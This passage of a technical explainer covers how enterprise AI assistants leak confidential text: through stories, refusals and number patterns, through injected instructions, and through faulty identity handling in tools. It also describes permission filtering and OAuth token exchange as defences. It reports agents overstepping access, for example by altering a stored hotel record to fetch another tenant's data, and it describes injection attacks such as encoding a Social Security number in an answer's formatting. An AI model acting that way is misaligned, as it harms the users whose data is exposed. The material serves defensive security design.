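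No story contained its secret word, but the guesser was still right 79% of the time for Llama 4, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 64% and 78% for three other models. One story whose secret word was "violin" described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". Given only the story and up to 20 guesses at the exact word, the guessers named it in 45 of 210 trials.

The instruction helped most models. Without it, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the instruction lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points. It made no difference for Opus. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the guesser was right slightly less than 50% of the time, which also reveals information, since a reader who knows that the guesser tends to be wrong can reverse its choice. The researchers then told the models to avoid every theme connected with the word.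 Exact guesses fell to 2 in 210, but in the two-story test the guesser's accuracy dropped far below 50% for most models, to 25% for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4, because their stories avoided the secret so clearly that the guesser usually chose wrong.

Short texts revealed much less about the secret. When the models wrote short jokes, the guessers scored between 46% and 55%, mainly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Opus told one joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secrets. Five-paragraph essays revealed little for any model except Llama 4.

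These secrets were single words in very short prompts, where they have more influence than they would among pages of company documents. Creative writing also gives the model unusual freedom in what to write. Holtzman and West give an example closer to office work, in which a financial assistant is told not to mention that its company is short of capital. When asked for a report on an unrelated topic, it writes about "running out of money" and having "sufficient capital". Mara's request for advice about next quarter gives the model similar freedom.

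### Checks on the finished answer

*String matching* means that code searches the answer for forbidden text and removes or blocks what it finds. It works very well for secrets that have only one useful form, such as a password. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that compared each response with a list of known secret values let none through in 15,000 attacks, because persuading the model did not change the comparison.

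The redundancy plan has no such fixed form, so a filter would need to anticipate every way of wording it. "The sales team will shrink by a fifth" can become "one in five of your colleagues will leave" or "sales will go from 40 people to 32". *Protection Is Not One Event* tests this weakness. Without a filter, models copied long stretches of protected documents in 64% to 89% of cases. Blanking out any run of eight tokens that matched a protected source stopped the copying completely. But a simulated user who asked three questions, each based on the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B's filtered answers.

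After a single question, the rate was only 3.3%, so a company that tested its filter with one question at a time would have thought it nearly perfect. The sample was small, so the true rate after three questions could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 61%, and Qwen3-8B is a small model. Human readers compared answers from another model, Phi-4-14B, with the sources and found that the filter reduced substantial disclosure from 66.7% of cases to 38.9%.

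A *second model* that reads the answer before Mara does can catch paraphrases. But it usually needs the forbidden passage in its own prompt to recognize a leak, and it can make the same mistakes about permission as the model it checks. Its performance can also vary by language. *Protection Is Not One Event* describes a model that screened incoming requests and stopped extraction attempts in English, but 7.5% of attempts in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili led to leaks.

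Even a judge that never misreads an answer can miss information that the wording doesn't state. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 varying selections from 15 facts about a user and set it routine writing tasks. From the results, a second model identified 8.2% of the facts that had been in the prompt and wrongly reported 2.4% of those that hadn't. A small model trained on examples of Claude's writing identified 14.0% with the same false alarm rate.

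One of the tasks was an email about changes in the user's productivity. Both readers detected that the user had taken four days off for court, which the email stated. Only the trained reader detected that the prompt had also mentioned two books about adoption, which the email left out. The experiment covered a single user's profile, and 14% is still a low detection rate. But a judge that looks for statements in the text cannot detect facts the text leaves out.

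A checker would have to know how the model would have answered without the forbidden passage to reliably find traces of it in the answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe an earlier defence, PromptKeeper, which tests answers for leakage and replaces a suspicious one with an answer generated from a dummy prompt. A company that can produce an answer uninfluenced by the forbidden text would do better to send that answer every time.

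*Removing citations* is even weaker. Many assistants list the documents behind an answer, and a developer may hide links that the user can't open. Mara still reads that her team will lose a fifth of its people, but without a source she can't check the claim, and anyone who later investigates the leak has one less clue. If the remaining citations are numbered 1, 3 and 4, she can also see that a source is missing.

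### What a refusal gives away

A refusal is also an answer, so its probability has to meet the same condition. Suppose a filter blocks any answer that draws on the redundancy plan and shows "I can't discuss that" instead. Mara gets this message when she asks about job cuts in sales, but when she asks about job cuts in catering, she reads that the assistant found no documents. She now knows that a confidential document about cuts in sales exists, and she can check the other departments the same way.

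Models also leak secrets in their refusals. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested nine model set-ups with adversarial requests and a protected value already in the prompt. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials, and 27 of those answers quoted the value while refusing to give it. The leaks were concentrated in a few set-ups, and three of the nine never leaked. A developer who counted only refusals would have recorded more than half of the leaks as successes.

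Models also refuse in different ways. When Fairoze and colleagues asked models directly for a secret, some denied having one, while others acknowledged having confidential instructions. Serpa and colleagues describe one model whose pattern of refusals could help a user narrow down the code.

Avoiding a subject can be just as informative. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, most models changed their topics when told to keep well away from their secret words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but when the secret word was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. Anyone who had read the other stories could guess that it was avoiding the word.

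The safest reply about a document hidden from Mara is the one she would get if the document did not exist. A model gives that reply without pretending when the document is left out of its prompt, but if the document is included, the model has to imitate the reply convincingly every time.

### Numbers recovered from ordinary answers

Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether a model that never reveals a secret when asked directly can still leak it. They put a random number in the system prompts of eight commercial models, with an instruction to keep it private. They asked for the number in five ways, including ordering the model to repeat its whole prompt. No model revealed the number in any of the 160 trials.

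Next, the researchers gave the models harmless tasks, such as listing random numbers, writing a recipe or making up a quiz, and trained smaller language models to guess the secret from the outputs. The smaller models recovered two-digit secrets every time from both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They guessed four-digit secrets exactly 82% of the time for Opus and 44% for Gemini, compared with 0.01% by chance.

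These are the best results for each model across many tasks and methods of guessing. The 82% for Opus also depended on follow-up requests tailored to the digits already guessed, and fell to 44% with fixed requests. For GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, guesses of four-digit secrets stayed at chance level. With two-digit secrets, lists and tables of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing and conversation showed no detectable leakage.

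In a separate test with real user requests and single-digit secrets, the researchers deleted every digit from the answers and could still identify the secret from Opus's wording 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The test involved only 80 trials and ten possible secrets, but it rules out the explanation that the model was simply printing the number.

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that suppression causes much of the leakage. A model that must protect the number 47 tends to leave 47 out when it lists random numbers. If it otherwise chose evenly among the 100 two-digit numbers from 00 to 99, the chance that a particular number would never appear in 1,000 picks would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the missing number would reveal the secret. Real models choose some numbers more often than others, so a trained reader has to learn each model's pattern first. When the prompt contained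 several numbers of the same length, only the protected one could be recovered.

If suppression is the cause, a more forceful instruction could make the leak worse. The researchers compared a one-line request for privacy, their standard instruction and a long formal policy that prohibited stating, paraphrasing or encoding the number. The table shows the percentage of digits guessed correctly for two-digit secrets, where random guessing would get 10% right.

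| Model | One line | Standard instruction | Long policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 70 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 43 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 42 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24 | 23 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 11 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Opus and GPT-5.4 leaked far more under the long policy than under the one-line request. Each figure rests on only ten secret numbers, and the guessing models had trained on answers written under the standard instruction, so small differences mean little. But a company that responded to a leak by writing a sterner policy could easily make another leak more likely.

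Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how much a model's output reveals about a secret after strict filtering. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B a four-digit PIN, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. They threw away every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. Because they had a copy of the model, they could calculate how probable the remaining lists would be under different PINs. From about 20 lists per PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and 36 of the 50 were among their top five candidates out of 10,000.

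The method requires the model's weights, the wording of the prompt and the knowledge that the secret is a four-digit number. It worked much less well on two other small models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. When the task allowed only numbers from 1 to 10, Qwen's lists hardly varied, and accuracy in telling the secrets apart fell to chance.

Firmer instructions reduced leakage here. In a simpler test with four PINs and a control without one, the researchers identified the right case from a single list 79% of the time under the usual instruction. When the prompt warned the model that somebody would check its output for leaks, the rate fell to 44%, still well above the 20% expected by chance. Overall, a stronger instruction reduced leakage in Qwen, increased it in Opus and GPT-5.4, and reversed its direction in most of the models that wrote stories.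 A developer can't predict the effect of a confidentiality instruction without measuring it on the model in use, and would need to measure it again after every update.

### Whether Mara could do this

Whoever runs a company's assistant could reasonably object that Mara will not train a decoder. The researchers knew how long the secret was, could question the model as often as they liked, and in one case had its weights. Their secrets were random digits, whereas the redundancy plan is ordinary prose. Fairoze and colleagues did not try to recover free text, and they found that suppression needs an instruction that singles out a particular value. Nothing in these experiments suggests that Mara could rebuild a paragraph of the plan from a list of random numbers.

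Some of the attack's requirements are easier to meet than they sound. In the study of commercial models, most of the queries went to the public version rather than the system with the secret, so the company that owned the secret would not have seen them. The full preparation took 10,000 queries for two-digit secrets, at a cost of about $134 for Opus, and 200,000 queries for four-digit secrets, at about $5,000. An attacker pays this once per model and can then use the result on any assistant that runs on it.

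Prompt injection can make statistics unnecessary. In another experiment by Fairoze and colleagues, the attacker's message told a personal assistant to convey the user's nine-digit Social Security number through a feature of its formatting. Opus conveyed the whole number this way in 52 of 70 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29 of 70, although neither model disclosed it when asked directly. String matching would have caught almost all of the Opus trials, because Opus also wrote the number out in 69 of them, but Gemini never wrote it out.

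For most companies, though, mistakes are a bigger danger than any of this. The models in *CI-Work* put sensitive facts into their messages even though their users had no special knowledge or bad intentions. Mara doesn't need to recover the plan's wording either. She may only want a yes or no on whether her team is safe, and she can combine the assistant's advice with what she has noticed around the office.

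The reconstruction experiments show that an answer can pass every check on its wording and still depend on the secret. To fix this in the model, its developer would have to make the probability of each answer the same regardless of the protected text. Fairoze and colleagues think training could achieve this for a small, well-defined set of secrets, such as four-digit codes, but they don't know how to do it for arbitrary text.

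### What leaving the passage out guarantees

If the redundancy passage never enters the prompt, *s* disappears from the formula. Let *D* be the company's documents and *D*ᵤ the passages that user *u* may read. Code selects passages by some rule *f* that uses only the question *q* and the readable passages, so that

prompt = (instructions, *q*, *f*(*q*, *D*ᵤ))

Suppose two versions of the company's files differ only in what Mara may not read. In one, the redundancy plan cuts her team, and in the other the plan doesn't exist. *D*ᵤ is the same in both, so the prompt is the same, and each possible answer has the same probability under both versions. This is true of any model and any wording of the question. A developer can confirm it by comparing the two prompts, without studying the model.

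The guarantee holds only if the choice of permitted passages doesn't depend on forbidden ones. A search that ranks everything and then removes the plan can break this condition, because the plan may have pushed a permitted passage off the list. An agent can also break it. Suppose its first search runs with the rights of a service account and finds the plan. The model reads the plan and writes a second query about notice periods in sales. Code then discards the plan and puts only the results of the second search into the prompt for Mara's answer. Mara may read all of these passages, but they were selected because of the plan, and a page about notice periods strongly hints at the plan's contents.

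The code also needs correct permissions. In the experiment in *Protection Is Not One Event*, filtering before retrieval kept out unauthorised documents as long as their labels were complete. When the researchers removed the labels from 12.5% of the documents and let the system treat unlabelled documents as open to everyone, long copied passages reappeared in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. A fail-safe default, which denies access to unlabelled documents, would have kept those documents hidden.

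The guarantee covers passages, not the facts in them. If a manager has mentioned the job cuts in an email that the whole sales team can read, the model can still reveal the cuts to anyone on that team.

### Removing part of a passage

Leaving out a whole passage can discard text the user is allowed to read. A meeting note might explain a new pricing tool to the sales team and mention the redundancy plan in one sentence. *Redaction* before the prompt removes that sentence and keeps the rest. The conditioning argument applies to the removed sentence as it does to a whole passage, as long as code removes it before the model reads anything.

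Redaction is most dependable when the restricted parts are in known places. If a staff record stores name, office and salary as separate fields, code can copy the name and office into the prompt and leave out the salary. In free text, a person or program must first find the sensitive parts. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that one method of anonymising names and other identifying details still left leakage rates of 0.17 on a collection of medical conversations and 0.33 on a set of company emails. Anonymisation also reduced the share of relevant passages that searches found, in some cases by up to 35%.

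The text around a cut can also reveal what was removed. From "Because of [removed], the sales floor will need 32 desks from May", Mara can learn nearly as much as from the original. Removing the whole sentence is safer. Storing the confidential part as a separate passage with its own access list is safer still, because no mark shows where it used to be.

Some systems use a language model to rewrite or summarise passages before they reach the main model. The rewriting model still has the forbidden sentence in its prompt, so its summary can depend on that sentence, and the main model's answer can depend on the summary. Redaction gives the same assurance as exclusion only if the program removes the text without letting its content influence what remains.

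Mara may be allowed to know a figure calculated from records she can't read, such as the average salary in sales, which she needs for a budget. It would be careless to put every salary in the prompt and ask the model for the average. Code can instead query the payroll database, calculate the average and put only the result in the prompt. The model's answer can then depend on the salaries only through the average, so no wording of the question will extract more about them from the model than the average contains.

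An average can still reveal one person's salary. In a team of one, the average is that person's salary. If ten people earn an average of £50,000 and the average rises to £51,000 when an eleventh joins, the newcomer earns £61,000, because 11 × 51,000 − 10 × 50,000 = 61,000. Code can block averages for very small groups, but that rule alone would not have protected the newcomer. Somebody who understands the payroll has to decide which totals Mara may receive and how often they may change.

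## Taking the user's identity from the authenticated session

A permission filter checks the identity of the person asking against the list of people allowed to read each passage, so it fails if that identity is wrong. If the server records Mara's question as coming from the head of HR, even a filter with no bugs will release the redundancy plan. The server therefore has to establish who Mara is before the model runs and store the result where neither she nor the model can change it.

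### From login to search

Mara logs in through her company's identity provider, the service that holds staff accounts and checks passwords. Her browser then sends proof of the login with every request, usually as a session cookie or a signed token. A session cookie contains a long random string, and the server keeps a table that links each string to a user. A signed token contains the user's details, with a signature that lets the server detect any change to them.

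When Mara asks what she should plan for next quarter, her request goes through these steps:

1. The cookie or token arrives with the question. If neither is there, the server refuses the request.
2. The server verifies it. For a cookie, the server looks up the string and confirms that the session is still open. For a token, it checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry time.
3. The server finds Mara's organisation and groups, either in the token or in the company directory.
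4. The server builds the principal from these facts and attaches it to the request.
5. The model reads the question and emits a search call that contains only search words.
6. The retrieval function takes the words from the call and the principal from the request, and searches the passages that this principal may read.

Mara's token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What the server confirms |
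|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's identity provider | The server trusts this provider |
| Audience | The document assistant | The provider meant the token for this service |
| Subject | Mara's account number | The account is still active |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today | The time has not passed |

The audience check is easy to forget. Mara also logs in to a lunch-ordering app through the same provider, and that app receives a genuine token containing her account number. If the assistant didn't check the audience, whoever runs the lunch app could send that token to the assistant and read Mara's documents.

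The signature protects all the other fields. In RS256, a common method, the identity provider turns the token's contents *m* into a number *H*(*m*), called a hash, and uses a private key *d* to compute the signature *σ*. The server checks the signature with the provider's public key, which consists of the numbers *e* and *N*. Leaving out some padding that the real method adds to the hash, the two calculations are

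*σ* = *H*(*m*)ᵈ mod *N*, and the token is genuine if *σ*ᵉ mod *N* = *H*(*m*)

If Mara changes "sales" to "hr-leads" in her token, the hash *H*(*m*) changes and the old signature no longer matches. She would need the private key *d* to make a new one.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested these checks on a working hotel-management system that AI agents can query. They sent requests with seven kinds of faulty credentials, including an expired token, a token with extra permissions added after signing, and a token with a header specifying that no signature was needed. The server refused all seven. They did not send a valid token in the same test, so the test doesn't show that the server accepts valid tokens.

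The code that reads groups from a verified token is also a security check, and Baig and colleagues found a bug in theirs during development. Group names contained a tenant's number, and the code accepted digits from any script, so two groups that looked different to an administrator, one written with Arabic-Indic digits and one with ordinary digits, gave access to the same tenant. The corrected code accepts only 0 to 9. Groups in a token can also go out of date, because they stay the same until the token expires. Looking them up in the directory requires a query but returns the current groups.

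A server handles many requests at once, so each request needs its own principal. If a developer keeps the principal in a variable that all requests share, a colleague's question can arrive while the server is still processing Mara's and replace her identity with the colleague's. Reusing database connections, which programs often do to save time, creates a similar risk. If the last user's permissions are still attached to the connection, the next user inherits them, and no error appears in the query or the log. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for every request, which took 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. Part of that delay came from a slow network path. They now think it would be better to reuse connections and reset the permissions each time, though they have not built this.

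### The search tool

A model learns how to call a tool from its *schema*, a description of the tool's name and arguments. One extra argument can undo all the work of verifying Mara's login:

```
// Faulty. The model sees: search(query, user_id)
function search(query, user_id):
    readers = {user_id} + directory.groups(user_id)
    return index.search(query, readable_by = readers)
```

The filter in this function is correct, but it runs for whichever user ID the model supplies. That will usually be Mara's, but the model may supply someone else's if Mara says she is asking on behalf of the head of HR, or if a retrieved document contains an instruction with another user's ID.

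```
// Corrected. The model sees: search(query)
function search(query, principal):    // the server supplies principal
    if principal is missing: raise an error
    readers = {principal.user} + principal.groups
    return index.search(query, readable_by = readers)
```

The corrected function still has two inputs, but the schema lists only the first. The host program fills in the second from the request when it executes the call. The function raises an error if the principal is missing, because some search software treats an empty filter as no filter, which could expose the whole index.

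### Removing, overwriting or rejecting the field

The cleanest fix is to remove the identity field from the schema, but a developer may be using a tool that somebody else wrote. In that case, the server can overwrite the field with the value from the session, or compare the two values and reject the call if they differ.

*Control A — Tool Firewall*, from the documentation of the web development package Laravel AI Guardrails, explains why the package overwrites the user ID in a tool call instead of checking that it matches the logged-in user. Legitimate calls often omit the ID, and a strict comparison would reject them. In its example, the model asks for a refund for user 999 while user 42 is logged in, and the tool runs for user 42. The package also replaces IDs nested inside other arguments, which a check of the top level would miss, and refuses the call if it contains an ID but nobody is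 logged in.

Overwriting has two weaknesses. First, the code needs a list of the field names that hold identities. By default, this package looks for four, including "user_id" and "account_id", so it would not overwrite a field called "employee" until someone added that name to the list. Second, the replacement can mislead the model. If the model requests a colleague's holiday balance and receives Mara's, it may report her balance as the colleague's.

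Rejecting a mismatch avoids that confusion and gives the security team something to investigate. It works well when each user has exactly one valid value, but when a user has several, a wrong one can pass the comparison, as Baig and colleagues showed with the hotel system. Their agents worked for someone who had rights to three hotels but was dealing with only one. The tool took a hotel number from the model and checked that the user had rights to that hotel. In 41 trials, the user's message gave an ordinary business reason for fetching another hotel's figures. Three GPT-5.6 models declined in all 15 of their trials. The other models tried in all 26 of theirs, and the server supplied the figures every time.

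When the researchers removed the hotel number field from the tool, none of 56 trials produced another hotel's data through it. But in 12 of those trials, agents got the data by altering the stored record of the current hotel, so that record must be kept where the agent cannot change it. A third version kept the hotel number field and added an instruction not to fetch other hotels' data. None of its 33 trials, all with Claude or GPT-5.6 models, leaked data, but that result is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 10%.

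The user in these trials had rights to all three hotels and asked for the comparison, so an agent that supplied it would satisfy many companies. The injection trials are more worrying because, when the tool had a hotel number field, a fake system message or a planted guest note led agents to fetch another hotel's data in 46 of 132 trials. Baig and colleagues report no leaks in 108 similar trials with the other two versions of the tool, but these used only Claude and GPT-5.6 models, which had resisted the same attacks when the field was there. The better argument for removing the field is that the server then has no field that accepts a hotel number from the model.

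The drawback of removing the identity field is that there is no record of when a model would have requested another user's data. A server can recover some of that evidence by rejecting and logging any call with an argument that isn't in the schema. Both the hotel system and the Laravel package can do this.

### Documents the model has to name

The server can supply Mara's identity because there is only one right answer for her request. It can't supply the name of the document she wants. If her search returns five passages and she asks to see the whole of the third source, the model has to pass that document's identifier to another tool, and the tool must check it:

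```
// The model sees: open_document(doc_id)
function open_document(doc_id, principal):
    doc = store.get(doc_id)
    if doc is missing or not may_read(principal, doc):
        return "No such document"
    return doc.text
```

This check is necessary even though the search has already applied Mara's permissions, because nothing forces the model to choose an identifier from the search results. It could copy one from an old email, from Mara's own message or from an injected instruction, or make one up that happens to exist. Opening whatever record a request names is a fault web developers have long known as an *insecure direct object reference*. Long random identifiers make guessing harder, but they turn up in shared links and logs.

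The system also has to check permissions on every call because, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, they can change after an earlier check. Surapani and colleagues therefore have the system decide at each tool call whether to allow it, instead of relying on a broad credential the agent received at startup.

Sometimes the model must choose among organisations as well as documents, for instance when an accountant works for several clients. Baig and colleagues give the model a first tool that lists only the organisations the user may act for. The model picks one, and the server checks the choice against the user's permissions before using it.

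A permitted record can refer to a forbidden one. In the hotel system, bookings refer to guest records in a shared register, and a returning guest's record may have been created at a different hotel. In the most affected link between two tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another tenant's record. A query that checked permissions only on the bookings would have disclosed names and telephone numbers from other hotels. The permission check therefore has to cover every record that a tool reads, including those the model did not request.

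### The ScopeGate audit

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three widely used agent products: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checked whether the values in a particular call were authorised before running the tool.

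The frameworks check types to varying degrees, for example that an amount is a number. These checks don't stop a refund from going to an attacker, because the attacker's account number has the right type too. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain's normal code a fixed call that changed a shop's payout account to an attacker's, and the code carried it out on a simulated payment system. LlamaIndex had the same gap in a companion test.

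Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that runs between the model and the tools. It refuses calls to tools that are not on a list, argument values outside an approved set, amounts above a ceiling, and repeatable actions that lack a trusted key to stop them running twice. It also refuses a call if the check hits an error. The operator supplies the rules, and no part of them may come from a model's output, because an injection that changed the call could then change the rule too.

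| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attacks, such as altered tool names and odd characters | None allowed |
| 29 unauthorised calls from a model that learned why earlier calls had failed | None allowed |
| 10 legitimate calls | None refused |
| 10 attempts by Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, to pay an attacker | All refused |

The numbers are small, and they should be read differently for code than for a model. The gate gives the same answer to the same call every time, so ten refused payouts to the same unapproved account amount to little more than one test, and covering different cases matters more than repeating one. An early version of ScopeGate blocked any amount greater than the ceiling but allowed "NaN" ("not a number"), because NaN is never greater than anything. A single well-chosen test exposed that bug. The ten legitimate calls are weak evidence about wrongful refusals,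 because a gate that refused a quarter of legitimate calls at random would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

Mellafe Zuvic designed both the gate and the tests, and the audit covers particular versions of the code with their default settings. Developers could add their own checks to any of the three products. ScopeGate would also need an addition before it could protect Mara's documents, because its published procedure sets the approved values per tool and every user gets the same list. A document tool needs a list that depends on the user, since the HR director may open the redundancy plan and Mara may not.

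### How frameworks pass the principal to a tool

Although the frameworks leave the decision to the developer, several let the developer give a tool information that the model doesn't supply. In LangChain, a developer can add a "runtime" parameter to the tool's function. The framework fills it in when the tool runs and leaves it out of the schema shown to the model. In one example from the documentation, a tool looks up a user's preferences, and the model sees only the argument for the preference's name. The runtime object includes a "context" for facts that stay fixed during a run, such as the user ID.

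The OpenAI Agents SDK, a framework for building agents, works similarly. OpenAI's *Context management* shows a program that stores a user's name and ID in an object and passes it to the agent's run, where every tool can read it. The object "is not sent to the LLM", according to the documentation. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) also separates the arguments that the model sets from a "Tool Context" that the developer can set, and its documentation recommends using the Tool Context to check the arguments. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to a tool* describes an older approach, which is to create a new tool for each request with the user ID already built in.

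With these mechanisms, a tool can still receive the wrong user ID or none at all. The object in OpenAI's framework is writable, so a badly written tool could change the user ID partway through a run. LangChain describes its context as immutable. LangChain can also pass the authenticated user directly to tools, but only when they run on its own Agent Server. During local development, that information is empty. A tool that skipped the permission filter when it found no user would work correctly in production but expose everything on a test machine that held real documents.

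Hidden values can also reach the model by accident. The tool in OpenAI's example puts the user's name in its result, which the model then reads. This is harmless for a name but dangerous for a password or an access token. A hidden argument may also appear in the schema because of a fault in the framework. LangChain's developers merged a fix for this, recorded in CodSpeed's *fix(core): exclude injected args from tool schema*. Developers can catch the problem with a test that fails if the schema the model receives contains a user ID.

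More importantly, none of these frameworks can verify the user ID in its context. The program that starts the run supplies the ID. If that program takes it from an unverified source, the ID may be false, and the framework will still pass it to every tool.

### Names that prove nothing

The conversation is the most obvious bad source of the user's identity. Mara can type that she is the head of HR, but the message does not change her permissions, even if she is standing in for the head of HR that week. In that case, an administrator should add her to "hr-leads" for the week, and the next lookup of her groups will include it.

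OpenAI recommends using the system prompt for information that is always useful, such as the user's name or today's date, and this lets the assistant greet Mara by name. A name there looks more official because the developer's program supplied it. But if the model copies an identity from the prompt into a tool call, the tool receives the model's version, which may differ from the identity the server verified.

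Mara controls her browser, so anything it sends apart from the verified cookie or token is only a claim, including a user ID in a hidden form field or a header that names the user. Headers are a common source of mistakes because companies often put a gateway in front of the assistant to check the login and pass on the user's identity in a header. If the gateway doesn't remove incoming headers with the same name, anyone can send one naming another user. The hotel system's gateway removes them all. Agent software may also receive a general-purpose field called "context" from the browser. *Runtime Context*, from the documentation of another toolkit, TanStack, warns developers not to confuse this field with the server's own context, where the authenticated user belongs.

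A conversation identifier specifies which conversation to continue but doesn't identify the user. LangChain, for example, uses a "thread_id" to find earlier messages and receives the user ID separately in the context. Suppose a colleague in HR sends Mara a link to a conversation about the redundancy plan. If the server takes the user's identity from that conversation, Mara's next search runs with her colleague's permissions. The server should check that Mara may open the conversation, as it would for a document, and run any new search with her own permissions.

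Tool results are the last of these sources, and the easiest to trust by mistake because they come from the company's own systems. A support ticket may name the person who requested the work, but whoever filled in the form chose that name. An agent that reads "requested by: head of HR" and searches on that person's behalf is relying on an unverified claim. Even an accurate directory entry only describes an account. It doesn't prove who is making the request, since Mara can also look up the head of HR in the staff directory.

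### When the server accepts an email address as proof

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for internal services such as IT support. Employees can ask its chatbot for help from other programs, such as Slack, so ServiceNow has to work out which of its accounts belongs to the person typing. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni discovered a serious flaw that could make ServiceNow choose the wrong account.

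ServiceNow had added new connections so that outside programs could reach its AI agents. Each connection had a secret that worked as the program's password. AppOmni found two faults in the design. The secret was the same for every ServiceNow customer, so ServiceNow couldn't use it to confirm that a request came from a program a particular customer had approved. Once a program had presented the secret, ServiceNow needed only an email address to link the person to an account. An email address doesn't prove that the person supplying it owns the account, because colleagues, customers and strangers may also know it.

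According to NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the US government's public entry for the flaw, someone who has not logged in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user is entitled to do. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. In his demonstration, Costello gained full administrator access because one of ServiceNow's default AI agents could create records anywhere in the system. AppOmni called the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date, but it sells security products for ServiceNow and so has an interest in describing the flaw that way. TechInformed notes that the official description is more cautious.

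AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it for most customers a week later, before the public disclosure in January 2026. CyberScoop reported that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated two days after the disclosure, that also lists no exploitation.

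ServiceNow's own code linked the email address to an account, and the chatbot and its agents then used that account's permissions, just as a search tool should use the principal that the server supplies. This did not require misleading the model, so even a tool with no user ID in its schema would have received the wrong user. Identity has to be established outside the model, by code that verifies who the user is.

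ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the powerful agent. AppOmni advises customers to require a second proof of identity, such as a code from an authenticator app, before linking anyone to an account. It warns that changing the setting isn't enough, because the script that makes the link must also request and check the code.

A false identity also corrupts the records investigators would use to detect it. Costello told TechInformed that ServiceNow's conversation logs do not show whether the user who started a conversation was an impostor. Baig and colleagues found the same problem in their experiment. The log attributed some agents' actions to whichever trial's session file the agents had presented, so the researchers had to use the times of the calls to work out which agent had made them.

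## Passing the user's identity to tools, other services and scheduled tasks

So far, the search has run inside the same server that verified Mara's login. In many companies, it runs in a separate service that the assistant calls over the network. That service doesn't have access to the principal that the assistant's server built, so the assistant has to send proof of who is asking with the call.

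### Three ways to call the search service

The simplest design uses a service account. The assistant logs in to the search service as itself, with access to the whole index, so Mara's questions look the same to the service as those from the head of HR. The assistant can add Mara's user ID to each call so that the service can filter by it, but the service can't verify the ID. A bug in the assistant, or a stolen password for its account, exposes everyone's documents.

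A database key can create the same problem. Many databases offer row-level security, which applies rules about who may read each row, but they also have administrator keys that bypass those rules. If a developer gives such a key to an agent that handles support tickets, a customer could write a ticket telling the agent to copy a table of passwords into its reply. If the agent obeys, the database runs the query, however well the row rules are written, because they don't apply to that key.

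In the second design, the assistant forwards the token that Mara's browser sent. The token identifies Mara, so the search service can now apply her permissions. But the token's audience is the document assistant, so the search service has to either skip the audience check or accept a token meant for several services. Any service that receives the token can then use it at the others, which the audience check was meant to prevent.

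The third design gives the assistant a new token for each service it calls. The token for the search service names both Mara and the assistant, and no other service accepts it.

| Design | Permissions that the search applies | Who appears in the search log | What a thief can do with the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | The assistant's | The assistant | Read the whole index |
| Mara's token, forwarded | Mara's | Mara | Act as Mara at every service that accepts the token |
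| New token for the search service | Those that Mara and the assistant share | Mara and the assistant | Search as Mara until the token expires |

Service accounts still suit the program that builds the index, which works for no particular user.

### How token exchange works

OAuth is a family of standards that let a program use a service on someone's behalf without learning their password. An *authorisation server* issues the program an access token, which the program presents to the service. In Mara's company, the identity provider does this job. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also called RFC 8693, define how a program can trade one token for another:

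1. Mara's question reaches the assistant with her token, whose audience is the assistant.
2. The assistant sends the authorisation server two tokens. Mara's is the *subject token*, which identifies the person the request is for. The assistant's own is the *actor token*, which identifies the program that will act for her. The request also names the search service and a *scope*, the kind of access the assistant wants.
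3. The authorisation server verifies both tokens and the assistant's own credentials, then decides whether the assistant may act for Mara. Her token can help by naming the assistant in a field called "may_act".
4. The authorisation server issues a new token.
5. The search service checks the new token's signature, audience and expiry time, takes Mara's identity from it, and applies her permission filter.

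The new token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
  "aud": "document-search",
  "exp": 1796398860,
  "scope": "passages:read",
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": { "sub": "document-assistant" }
}
```

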